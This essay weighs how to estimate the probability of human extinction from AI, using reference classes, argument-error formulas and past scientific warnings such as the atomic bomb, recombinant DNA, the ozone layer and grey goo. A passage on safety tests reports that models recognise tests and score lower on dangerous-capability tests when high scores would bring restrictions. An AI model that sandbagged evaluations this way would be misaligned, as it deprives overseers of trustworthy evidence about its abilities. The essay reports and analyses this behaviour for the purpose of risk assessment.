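A car insurer estimates risk from how often similar drivers have crashed, and its estimate might change by 20% or so if it chose a different set of drivers. Tetlock has argued that even unusual political events belong to some reference class, so a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation or as a country leaving an international agreement. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this works to a degree in politics, but they think AI extinction is so much less like anything in the past that no set of past cases can be used to estimate its probability.

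No large asteroid has hit the Earth in recorded history, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use a model to work out from them how often large ones should occur. No similar model exists for AI. Some researchers have tried to estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing computers with the brain, but this doesn't help predict whether people would lose control of it. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, complains that the discussion fails at an earlier step. He defines risk as the probability of a hazard multiplied by exposure and vulnerability to it, and he finds "AI" far too vague to be the hazard. He also asks which outcomes are supposed to be *similarly* bad to human extinction.

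A reader's comment under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raises another difficulty. Astronomers can estimate the chance that an asteroid will hit Earth if people do nothing, and governments can then decide whether to prepare to deflect it. AI has no such baseline, because getting a system to do what people want is also part of making a product that sells. Anyone who gives a p(doom) therefore has to guess how much safety work companies will do anyway.

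That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 persuasion tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at nearly zero. Both groups supported their figures mostly with speculation anyone might offer. Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of about 50% among people who came to an event at Harvard, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered nearly the same question. The attendees had chosen to come, and their question specified that AI development would go on unimpeded.

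Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments shouldn't restrict AI based on such numbers, because a government that limits people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, and an expert's feeling that the risk is about 10% isn't such a reason. They prefer policies that help whether the risk is large or negligible.

A technical product manager at Metaculus replied in *a case for nuanced risk assessment* that probabilities make forecasters accountable, because other people can see who keeps predicting AI progress correctly. This is a good defence of forecasts about next year's models, which Narayanan and Kapoor also support, but it doesn't help with extinction. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes a stronger reply. Its example is the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers had no large trials to draw on when they warned against launching it. Risk managers often have to use imprecise, disputed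 probabilities based on expert judgement, because they have to compare their options, including doing nothing.

Narayanan and Kapoor sometimes make such judgements themselves. They say that restricting AI development would probably *increase* the risk of extinction, and another reader asked how they could know that if the forecasts are so unreliable. When Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist with a p(doom) of 15%, they remarked that this was about a thousand times higher than what they would call optimistic. That implies a threshold of about 0.015%, a surprisingly precise figure for this subject.

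Their argument works well against a law justified only by someone's estimate of 10%. It doesn't show that the true figure is small, and a legislator who rejects every estimate still has to decide how seriously to take the danger. *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes what they think is the most likely course for AI without attaching probabilities to it. They want governments to make reducing uncertainty a major policy goal and to prepare society to withstand many kinds of shocks.

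### Which past cases to count

The usual comparisons can't settle the probability of extinction, but they show how much the estimate depends on which comparison a person picks. A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace turns past cases into a probability. If something has happened *s* times in *n* tries, the chance that it happens next time is (*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). The counts in the first three rows of this table are invented. The last row uses common estimates of the share of large-mammal genera that died out on different continents.

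| Reference class | Cases | Extinctions | Suggested chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| New technologies of every kind | 1,000 | 0 | 0.1% |
| Technologies that could kill hundreds of millions | 5 | 0 | 14% |
| Predictions that the world would end | 200 | 0 | 0.5% |
| Large mammals after people arrived | Several continents | About a fifth (Africa) to nearly nine-tenths (Australia) | 20–90% |

The first two rows are both about technology, and the second gives a much higher probability only because it contains so few cases. Laplace's rule starts at 50% when there is no evidence, and five cases don't change that by much. People can therefore get the number they want by choosing what to count, whether that is every invention since the plough for a low estimate or only nuclear weapons and a few others for a high one.

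Sceptics like the third row because every prediction of the end of the world has been wrong. Most of those predictions came from prophets rather than people who had built the thing they feared, so warnings by scientists make a fairer comparison. Counting any of the first three classes can also mislead, because somebody has to be alive to do the counting. The number of past human extinctions will therefore always be zero, however dangerous the world is. Near misses are better evidence because survivors can count them.

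People who worry about extinction tend to have the last row in mind. The Neanderthals also disappeared after modern people arrived, although a changing climate may have contributed to all these extinctions. But using this comparison means treating AI as something like a new species that is more capable than we are and has its own aims, which sceptics deny. At most, the row is evidence of how likely extinction would be if the first steps of the argument were true. People seem to choose the reference class that fits what they already think AI is, so LeCun would presumably reject this row and use the first.

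### The chance that the argument is wrong

In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) ask what to think when a scientific report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report gives the probability only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

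The upright line means "given". Suppose an argument puts the risk at one in a million, the argument is 99% likely to be sound, and the risk is 1% if it isn't. Then:

P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001

The resulting probability is about one in 10,000, a hundred times the argument's own figure of one in a million. Nearly all of it comes from the chance of a mistake in the argument, so lowering that figure further would hardly change the result.

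Serious mistakes are common enough for this to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 medical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. The designers of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb tested in 1954, expected an explosion of four to eight megatons and got 15 because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. The physicists who had checked whether the first nuclear test could ignite the atmosphere had to worry about the same kind of error.

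A particle collider in New York ran for five years before two researchers noticed a flaw in its safety argument. The argument put the danger below two in a billion per year, partly because natural collisions in space hadn't destroyed the Earth, but anyone able to make that observation must live on a planet that survived. The researchers repaired the argument, and the risk still came out tiny. When people worried about the larger collider in Geneva, one physicist spoke of a probability of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), but no human argument is reliable enough to justify a number that small.

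The same formula applies to confident statements about AI. The next table assumes that the risk is 5% if the speaker's argument is unsound.

| Risk if the argument is sound | Argument 90% likely to be sound | Argument 50% likely to be sound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 9.5% | 7.5% |
| 95% | 86% | 50% |

Someone who is 90% sure that LeCun is right about AI, and takes his figure to be 0.01%, should still put the risk at about 0.5%, fifty times his figure. The formula also lowers very high estimates. Yudkowsky puts the chance of doom above 95%, but someone who thinks his argument is 90% likely to be sound should raise humanity's chance of survival from 5% to 14%. Estimates near the middle change much less. Neither side's argument is nearly as rigorous as the physicists', so 90% is probably too high for both.

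The weak point is the 5%, the assumed risk if LeCun's argument fails. If the listener puts that risk at only 0.1%, her answer drops from 0.5% to about 0.02%. LeCun's argument can't supply the figure because, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, no model can estimate the risk in the case where the model is wrong. So the formula shows that extreme confidence is a mistake, but it can't be used to find the right number.

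Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning would not forbid everything, even though nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Nobody knows of any way for a pencil to do it, so not dropping it seems just as likely to be fatal, and the two risks cancel out. AI is different because people can describe how it might destroy the world, even if they disagree about every step.

Separate arguments can together justify more confidence than any one alone. Physicists defended the Geneva collider by saying that any tiny black holes it made would evaporate. They added that if the black holes didn't evaporate, they would have an electric charge, and charged black holes from natural collisions would already have got stuck in planets and stars and visibly damaged them. Even if both claims were wrong, the survival of certain old, dense stars would rule out the dangerous kinds of black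 hole. LeCun also has several arguments, including gradual progress, built-in safeguards and defensive AI. If each of these three had an independent 10% chance of failing, all of them would fail only one time in a thousand. But they aren't very independent, because they all rely on people being able to keep at least some very capable systems under control.

### A range in place of a number

Some philosophers and statisticians think that a person with so little evidence should have a range of probabilities, such as 1% to 20%, instead of a single number, if the evidence gives her no good reason to prefer one value in the range to another. This approach is called imprecise probability. Shane Legg of Google DeepMind has given a range of 5–50%, according to Growiec and Prettner, although he may have meant only that he wasn't sure.

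A range of 1% to 20% still implies that extinction is less likely than not, and far more likely than winning a lottery. A person can also compare the range with the level of risk that would justify a particular decision. A commenter on Marcus's blog, who studies AI risk models for a doctorate, recommends starting with that level, because people care about p(doom) mainly as a guide to how much they should give up to reduce it. If a safety measure is justified whenever the risk is above 0.1%, everyone whose estimate falls in the range should support it. If a stricter measure is justified only above 10%, the range shows that the evidence doesn't settle the matter, whereas a single figure of 8% or 12% would seem to.

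New evidence can raise both ends of a range of probabilities without bringing a listener any closer to a single number. In the earlier example, a founder's warning had a likelihood ratio of 3.5. A listener who begins with a range of 0.1% to 10% for the claim that the risk is serious should move to about 0.35% to 28% after hearing it.

The obvious objection to giving a range is that its ends are as arbitrary as a single number in the middle. Someone who gives a range of 1% to 20% would have to explain why it shouldn't be 0.5% to 30%. The most cautious range, 0% to 100%, is useless because no evidence can move either end.

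Another way to show uncertainty is to say how likely each level of risk is. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates gives a best estimate of 1.6% for the risk of a catastrophe from AI that escapes control. But he warns that averages mislead when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude, and he prefers to say that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%. For example, suppose one person is sure that the risk is 5%. Another thinks there is a 90% chance that AI is easy to control and the risk is 0.1%, and a 10% chance that it is hard to control and the risk is 50%. Her average is also about 5%, so the two would take the same side of a bet. But she has much more to gain from research, because learning whether AI is easy to control would move her estimate to either 0.1% or 50%.

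### When no sign of danger is reassuring

People who dismiss the warnings often say that there is no evidence for them. How much this counts against the warnings depends on whether a real danger would have produced evidence by now. Someone who smells no smoke can be fairly sure that the kitchen isn't burning, but she can't rule out a carbon monoxide leak the same way, because the gas has no smell.

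Suppose someone starts with a 10% belief that some danger is real. If a real danger would have had a 90% chance of giving an early sign, and there are never false alarms, seeing no sign should lower their belief to about 1%. If that chance was only 10%, their belief should fall to about 9%.

AI seems to have some of both. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in Noema, argues that a rogue AI would face many physical limits and that researchers would have several "natural checkpoints" at which to deal with more ordinary problems first. If that is right, a long period without trouble would be very reassuring, but trouble has already started. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, and found that AI systems weren't yet capable of causing a loss of control, partly because agents kept failing at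 long tasks. The Hugging Face break-in came five months later. There is now some evidence for the early steps of the argument, but still none for the last.

Safety tests have become less reassuring for a different reason. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, and that in some experiments models scored lower than usual on tests of dangerous abilities when they had information that a high score would lead to restrictions. A dangerous model that recognises a test is more likely to pass it, so a pass is weaker evidence of safety.

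People who worry about AI can misuse this point, because the tests are useless if no result could count in a model's favour. Anyone who raised her estimate after the July break-in must have had in mind some outcome that would have lowered it. For example, if she expected trouble once thousands of agents had worked for a year with real access to company systems, a year without any should reassure her a little.

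### The evidence dilemma

The safety report describes loss of control as having an "uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity". Its senior advisers included both Hinton and Narayanan, though it may not reflect either's views. It calls the resulting problem for governments the "evidence dilemma". If they act too early, they may lock in rules that don't work or that do harm, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people exposed to a danger they could have reduced.

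The evidence is slow to arrive for several reasons. Bengio and colleagues explain that developers can't always predict what a new model will do, and that tests before release are a poor guide to what happens afterwards. Companies keep much of what they know to themselves, and the best systems improve from month to month while major laws take years. These problems affect evidence of both safety and danger, so they don't by themselves support acting early.

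Some writers respond by asking for proof first. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* argues that we should dismiss long-range forecasts made with low confidence and concentrate on harms that people can already observe. This is sensible for most dangers, because it keeps governments from acting on every alarming claim, and people can usually repair the damage if a danger turns out to be real. But nobody could repair an extinction. The only conclusive proof that AI can kill everyone would be its doing so, and anyone who insists on that proof could never act on the warning. A reasonable sceptic should therefore say what evidence short of proof would be enough.

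The Challenger engineers faced a demand of this kind in January 1986. They had found damage to the rubber seals on earlier flights and feared that cold weather would make it worse, but they couldn't show that the seals would fail. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later testified that they normally had to prove a launch was safe, but the night before this launch they had to prove it wasn't. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after take-off, and all seven people on board died. The engineers had stronger evidence than people who warn about AI, since they had damaged seals to show and knew which part might fail. But the managers could have delayed the launch until a warmer day without first agreeing on a probability.

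## What earlier warnings from scientists show

Scientists have often warned the public about their own fields, and both sides of the AI debate cite the results. Sceptics cite Paul Ehrlich, the biologist who wrongly predicted mass famines for the 1970s, while believers cite the chemists who were right about the ozone layer. Either case alone gives a poor idea of how such warnings turn out.

### The atomic bomb

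In the summer of 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb would set the atmosphere on fire. The explosion might be hot enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air, releasing energy that would heat the surrounding air and spread the reaction across the planet. Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the American bomb project, took this seriously. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reports that he recalled thinking it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind.

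Hans Bethe soon found reasons why an atomic bomb couldn't ignite the atmosphere, and work on the bomb continued. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote up a full calculation in August 1946, a year after the first test. They compared the energy the reactions could produce at each temperature with the energy hot electrons would radiate away. Where they didn't know a number, they assumed the most dangerous value. The losses always exceeded the gains, though only by a factor of about 1.6 at the worst temperature, and no bomb then under consideration could heat enough air to that temperature. The three still asked for more research, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. In 1979 two physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory ruled out the danger for both air and sea. They found that igniting the oceans would take twenty times as much deuterium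 as seawater contains and a bomb of 20 million megatons.

Edward Teller's warning that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere was an expert warning of extinction, and it was a false alarm. Teller risked nothing by raising it, and his colleagues could answer it with physics they mostly already knew.

By 1945 some of the physicists were more worried about governments. James Franck, a Nobel laureate at the project's Chicago laboratory, led a committee that reported to the Secretary of War that June. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017), Eugene Rabinowitch wrote most of the text, which predicted that other countries might have bombs within ten years. The committee wanted the United States to demonstrate the bomb somewhere uninhabited and then seek international control, because it thought a surprise attack on Japan would make an arms race hard to avoid. The scientists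 say in *The "Franck Report"* (1945) that they don't presume to speak with authority on national and international policy.

Four of the most eminent colleagues of Franck's group, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence, Robert Oppenheimer and Arthur Compton, disagreed with it. They advised the government that no technical demonstration was likely to end the war. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), neither they nor the committee they advised seriously considered the proposals for international control. Like Franck's group, they denied having any special competence in politics. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, so Franck's group was right about the arms race and, if anything, too cautious about the date. It is much less clear whether the group's remedy would have worked, because Soviet spies were already inside the project.

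Leo Szilard, who had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, tried to reach the president directly. Mitchell's *The First Nuclear Protest* quotes an early draft of Szilard's petition that called atomic bombs "a means for the ruthless annihilation of cities". Szilard and 69 others signed the final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), on 17 July. By then the FBI was following him, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had written to Winston Churchill's science adviser about how to deal with him. Neither the president nor the Secretary of War saw the petition before Hiroshima, according to the museum's introduction to the *Szilard Petition*.

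Szilard's earlier warning had been far more successful. In 1939 he helped write the letter in which Albert Einstein told President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Germany never came close, but fear of a German bomb led the United States to build the weapon that Szilard later tried to stop. So a warning can be reasonable and persuasive and still help create a danger. AI companies that say they must build superintelligence before somebody worse does could repeat this mistake.

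### Castle Bravo

The United States tested Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb, on Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. It was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers expected. In this case the experts' reassurances were wrong. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and the authorities had to evacuate more than 230 people, according to the National Security Archive's *Castle BRAVO at 70* (2024). One of the fishermen died that September. The public outcry contributed to the 1963 treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*.

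The usual explanation for why the designers got the yield so wrong appears to be false. It holds that they overlooked a reaction in which lithium-7, more than half of the lithium in the fuel, produces tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. Ord and colleagues accept this explanation, and *The Black Hole Case* (2009), an article about lawsuits over particle colliders, repeats it. But Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, report that modern calculations at Los Alamos give lithium-7 only a minor part in the explosion, and that colleagues at Livermore got similar results with their own programs. The designers did know little about the reaction, and the best figure for how readily it happens rose more than sixfold in the four months after the test. Bates and Chadwick suspect the error came instead from the equations for how materials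 behave under extreme conditions, but say the real reason may never be fully understood.

The corrected story is more worrying than the familiar one, because somebody could have caught a single missing reaction, but seventy years later the laboratories that design these weapons still can't explain what went wrong. The error was also larger than the 1.6 margin in the calculation about igniting the air. That comparison is a little unfair, because Konopinski and his colleagues had deliberately overestimated the danger, but it shows why a calculation by excellent physicists doesn't always settle a question.

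The fallout should have surprised people less than the yield did. The United States had exploded a large hydrogen bomb on a coral reef in 1952, with much the same kind of contamination. Wellerstein (2013) explains in *Castle Bravo revisited* that the wind carried that fallout over open sea, where nobody was measuring it, and that many of the planners came to believe there had been very little. They took this as evidence of safety, when they had only been lucky with the wind.

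### Gene splicing

The biologists of the 1970s are probably the closest match to Hinton and Bengio, because they warned about a technique they had just invented. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to combine DNA from a monkey virus that can cause cancer with DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) describes how Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, heard about the plan from Berg's student Janet Mertz and told Berg of his dismay. Berg was indignant, but he couldn't be sure his staff were safe, so he held off on the experiment.

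Two years later Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer made gene splicing much easier, and Berg began getting calls from scientists who wanted the materials for experiments they had hardly thought about. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, published in July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would have joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The eleven signatories, who included Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Every laboratory complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

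The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, to decide how to end it. In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), Berg, Baltimore and colleagues recommended resuming most of the work with precautions matched to the estimated risk, from lab coats to airlocks, and postponing a few experiments. They also wrote that many of the hazards might prove less serious or less likely than they suspected. Watson now opposed the rules, as did the geneticist Joshua Lederberg. They warned that regulating risks nobody could quantify might bring police into the laboratory, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015).

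The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most recombinant DNA research, issued strict guidelines in 1976. For some experiments, researchers had to use weakened bacteria of which only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) describes how quickly the rules then loosened. By 1978 the NIH had found them unnecessarily restrictive. In 1981 it exempted work with the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which about 80% of studies used. But the guidelines remained mandatory for institutions with NIH funding, because the agency's advisory committee rejected a proposal to make them voluntary.

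Berg's warning caused him more trouble than he had expected. Harvard's plans for a new laboratory led the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, to ask whether scientists would create a monster, and the city imposed its own pause. By 1978 members of Congress had introduced 16 bills to regulate the research, Distillations reports, and Berg told a senator that the experience had become "nightmarish and disastrous". None of the bills became law, and Berg's career survived. He won a Nobel Prize in 1980.

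The warning about recombinant DNA was largely wrong as a prediction of danger. In *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (2004), Berg writes that the overwhelming view by then was that those who had seen no risk at all were right. Scientists had done hundreds of millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health. Sceptics of the AI warnings can fairly cite this as a case where a field's leading inventors overestimated a danger they understood better than almost anyone.

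The warning was still reasonable in 1974. Nobody knew how long altered bacteria would survive in the gut, a few years of experiments could answer the question, and waiting for some of the answers would do little harm. There was hardly any industry to object, although Stanford applied for a patent on the method during the pause, and Genentech, the first big company to use it, started in 1976 (*Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* covers the commercial history). Berg doubted that another Asilomar would work for disputes full of economic self-interest and clashing values, and disputes over AI involve plenty of both.

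### Mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries warned in the journal *Science* about mirror bacteria, which don't exist. Many of the molecules of life could come in two forms that mirror each other, like a pair of gloves, but living things use only one form to build their proteins and only one to build their DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Immune systems recognise many germs by the shape of their molecules, so they might not detect it, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria couldn't infect it. If it could find enough to eat, it might spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

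The group included two Nobel laureates and several people who had hoped to make a mirror cell. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, gave up her work on one. The group thought that a mirror bacterium was probably at least ten years away, and published a technical report of about 300 pages so that other scientists could check it for mistakes. Ting Zhu, a Chinese biochemist who makes mirror-image enzymes, replied that such cells are very far off and that a broad ban would hold back useful research. The group didn't want to stop work on mirror molecules, some of which could make good drugs. Since then, most of the argument has been about which steps towards a living mirror cell researchers should avoid.

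In January 2026 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* included mirror life among its reasons for moving its Doomsday Clock closer to midnight, and said the world still had no plan for dealing with it. The warning might be wrong, since nobody can test a mirror bacterium without making one. But unlike people who worry about AI, researchers can test parts of the argument, such as how the immune system responds to mirror proteins, and lose little by not making the whole cell.

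### The ozone layer

Also in 1974, Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina of the University of California, Irvine, asked what became of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators. Manufacturers liked them because they reacted with almost nothing. For the same reason, nothing in the lower atmosphere would break them down, so they would drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would split them and release chlorine:

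Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom destroys an ozone molecule and comes out unchanged, so a single atom can destroy tens of thousands of them. Ozone shields the ground from ultraviolet light, and losing much of it would cause more skin cancer and damage crops.

The CFC industry fought back. One trade magazine suggested that Rowland might be working for the KGB, and for about a decade hardly any university chemistry department invited him to speak. But other scientists could check each step of the argument. They found CFCs in the stratosphere, and then chlorine monoxide (ClO), which the proposed reactions would produce there. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978.

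As chemists refined their models, the predicted loss of ozone fell from about 16% in 1979 to a few per cent by 1984, and someone judging the warning that year could have called it exaggerated. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over part of Antarctica had dropped by about 40%. Rowland and Molina hadn't predicted that drop because they didn't know about reactions on the icy clouds that form there. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut CFCs and later to phase them out, chemical companies supplied substitutes, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. Rowland and Molina shared a Nobel Prize with Paul Crutzen in 1995.

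### Grey goo

Eric Drexler, an American engineer, popularised the idea of building things atom by atom with tiny machines. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), he also warned that a machine able to copy itself from ordinary materials might outcompete living things and reduce the biosphere to dust, a scenario that became known as "grey goo".

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, brought the fear to a wider public in April 2000 with an essay in *Wired*, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". He worried about three technologies that could copy themselves, namely engineered organisms, nanomachines and intelligent robots, and proposed that people give up the most dangerous research. The chemist Richard Smalley, who had won a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued that Drexler's machines were impossible because they required mechanical fingers that could place atoms one at a time,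 and no such fingers could work. He later accused Drexler of frightening children. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and the two never settled the matter.

In 2004 Drexler revised his warning. He and Chris Phoenix argued that useful nanomachines would not need to copy themselves, since a small factory could make them more efficiently, and that a runaway copier would be too hard to build by accident. They still thought somebody might build one on purpose. Drexler also said he wished he had never used the term "grey goo".

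Nobody has built either kind of machine, so neither his warning nor his revision has been tested. But his reasoning is useful because he considered what manufacturers would want. The dangerous design would be harder to make and no better as a product, so they would have little reason to pursue it. AI companies have the opposite incentive, because customers pay for the same independence that makes an agent dangerous.

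### Failed forecasts

Ehrlich, who studied butterflies at Stanford, declared in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that the battle to feed humanity was over and that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, whatever anyone did. Famines killed people in that decade, probably a few million, but food production grew faster than the population, partly because plant breeders had developed wheat and rice with much higher yields. World population has more than doubled since 1968.

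Ehrlich's arithmetic about population was fine, but he wrongly assumed that farming couldn't keep up, which was a question for agronomists. In 1980 he bet the economist Julian Simon that five metals would become more expensive over ten years as people used them up. All five fell in price after inflation, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. None of this hurt him much. He stayed famous, and four decades after *The Population Bomb* came out he called it too optimistic.

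In January 1991, the astronomer Carl Sagan warned that if Iraq set fire to Kuwait's oil wells, the smoke could rise high enough to ruin harvests across southern Asia. Iraq set fire to hundreds of wells, but the smoke stayed low and the worst effects were local. Sagan later listed the forecast among his own errors.

A fair test of any forecaster is whether they revise their view when the evidence changes. Berg, Sagan and Drexler did. Hinton often changes his estimates, which makes him harder to quote but is better than Ehrlich's habit of not revising his.

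### How AI compares

The table leaves out Castle Bravo because it was a failed reassurance.

| Warning | Could anyone test the mechanism? | Did the field agree? | Was stopping cheap? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burning atmosphere, 1942 | Yes, by calculation | Yes, that it was safe | No | No danger |
| Nuclear arms race, 1945 | Only by waiting | No | No | Came true |
| Famine, 1968 | Only by waiting | No | No | Mostly wrong |
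| Gene splicing, 1974 | Yes, within a few years | On a pause, but not on the danger | Yes | Little danger |
| Ozone loss, 1974 | Yes, link by link | Mostly, after a few years | Fairly | Came true |
| Grey goo, 1986 and 2000 | No | No | Yes, nobody was close | Partly withdrawn |
| Mirror life, 2024 | In part | Mostly | Yes | Unknown |
| Extinction from AI, 2023 | Early steps only | No | No | Unknown |

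The warning about AI can be tested better than the one about grey goo, but not as well as the one about gene splicing. Researchers have some evidence for the early steps of the AI argument, which nobody had for Drexler's machines, but none for the last step. The ozone case suggests that such early evidence can still be useful, since chemists confirmed the first steps of that argument years before anyone saw serious damage. But those steps were all ordinary chemistry, while the later steps of the AI argument depend on a kind of system that nobody has seen.

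AI researchers agree less than the scientists worried about mirror life do. They are more like the biologists at Asilomar, who mostly accepted some precautions while disagreeing about whether there was any danger.

AI looks worst when we compare how much people would have to give up to stop. The biologists gave up seven months of a few kinds of experiment, and chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs. A long pause in AI would cost companies and their investors enormous sums, and each country would worry that its rivals were cheating. The table also suggests that people were more likely to pause or give up the work when they had less to lose by stopping. So AI companies' continued building is weak evidence that the danger is small, just as the biologists' pause was weak evidence that the danger from their experiments was large.

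### Why nobody can read off a success rate

Six of the eight warnings in the table have a known result, and two of those six came true. We can't infer much from this about the chance that Hinton is right.

These cases are famous, and warnings usually become famous by being dramatically right or dramatically wrong. If a chemist worries about a solvent and tests then show it to be harmless, the warning is rarely written about. In 2013 Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner tried a more systematic count for the European Environment Agency. They examined 88 cases that critics had called false alarms about health or the environment, and judged that only four clearly were. This is evidence against the idea that experts are always raising false alarms. But many of the other cases were still unresolved, and the list included only alleged false alarms, so neither this count nor the famous cases can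 show how often warnings in general turn out to be right.

Successful action also makes a true warning look false. Suppose scientists issue 100 warnings, 30 of them about real dangers, and people act on half of the true warnings and half of the false ones. If action always works, 15 disasters follow. A historian who counts disasters will conclude that 85% of the warnings were false alarms, although only 70% were. If people instead act on nine in ten of each, only three disasters follow, and the apparent rate of false alarms rises to 97%.

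This argument can become an excuse, because anyone whose predicted disaster doesn't happen can say that the warning prevented it. Sometimes it is possible to check. Engineers warned that computers storing years as two digits would fail when the year 2000 began. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and little went wrong. But little went wrong in countries that had spent much less, either, which suggests that some of the spending was unnecessary. There was a similar test of gene splicing when the NIH relaxed its rules, and nobody got hurt. With CFCs, scientists could measure the damage before governments acted. No such comparison is possible for a warning of human extinction, because every country would share the same outcome.

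Only a few of the older warnings were about extinction. Physicists' calculations dispelled the fear that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and Drexler withdrew much of what he had said about grey goo. A sceptic could point out that no extinction warning has come true, but if one had, nobody would be left to record it.

People can at least check the parts of a warning that predict something short of extinction. Franck's committee said that other countries could have the bomb within ten years, and one had it in four. Rowland and Molina said that chlorine from CFCs would reach the stratosphere, and it did. Ehrlich predicted famines within a particular decade, and they did not happen. Bengio's claim that AI agents will misbehave more severely as they become more capable, unless developers train them differently, is another prediction that people can check.

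## What it is reasonable to do, and what people have done

Believing a warning is separate from acting on it. Homeowners buy fire insurance without believing that their houses will burn down, and some smokers keep smoking even though they are sure that cigarettes are killing them. Someone may still have good reason to support precautions even if they think AI will probably never threaten humanity. People who are sure that it will may have no useful way to help.

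### The expected-loss rule

Economists and engineers often use a simple rule to decide whether a precaution is worth its price. Take it if:

probability of the disaster × share of that risk removed × size of the loss > cost of the precaution

If a $300,000 house has a 1% chance of burning down this year, and sprinklers would halve that chance, the sprinklers are worth up to $1,500 a year (0.01 × 0.5 × $300,000).

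Gowers used the same rule to get his figure of more than eight million lives that mathematicians might save. The world has about 8.2 billion people, and 0.1% of that is 8.2 million. His 0.1 percentage points are the risk multiplied by the share of it that mathematicians would remove. If the risk is 10%, they would have to remove a hundredth of it, and if it is 1%, a tenth. If it is 0.01%, the figure often given for LeCun, they couldn't achieve the reduction, because it would be larger than the whole risk.

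Removing a hundredth of all the danger from AI is a lot to expect of one small field. Jacob Tsimerman, who founded the institute that Gowers advises, thinks something like a treaty to slow AI down would probably do far more. But paying mathematicians to try can be worthwhile even if they remove far less than a hundredth. Suppose an institute costs $20 million and removes one-millionth of a 10% risk of extinction. It would save 820 lives in expectation, at about $24,000 each. American regulators generally treat preventing one death as worth more than $10 million.

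People who use the rule this way tend to forget that a precaution can also raise the risk. Money for safety research might pay to train people who then help AI companies move faster, much as Szilard's fear of a German bomb helped to produce an American one. An action that raised the risk by 0.1 percentage points would add 8.2 million expected deaths. The size of the stakes is therefore a reason to examine what a precaution will do, as well as a reason to take one.

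### Bengio's one per cent

Bengio thinks much lower odds than Hinton's would be enough to act on. In 2025 he said that extinction, or even the destruction of democracy, is so bad that a 1% chance of it is "not acceptable" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*).

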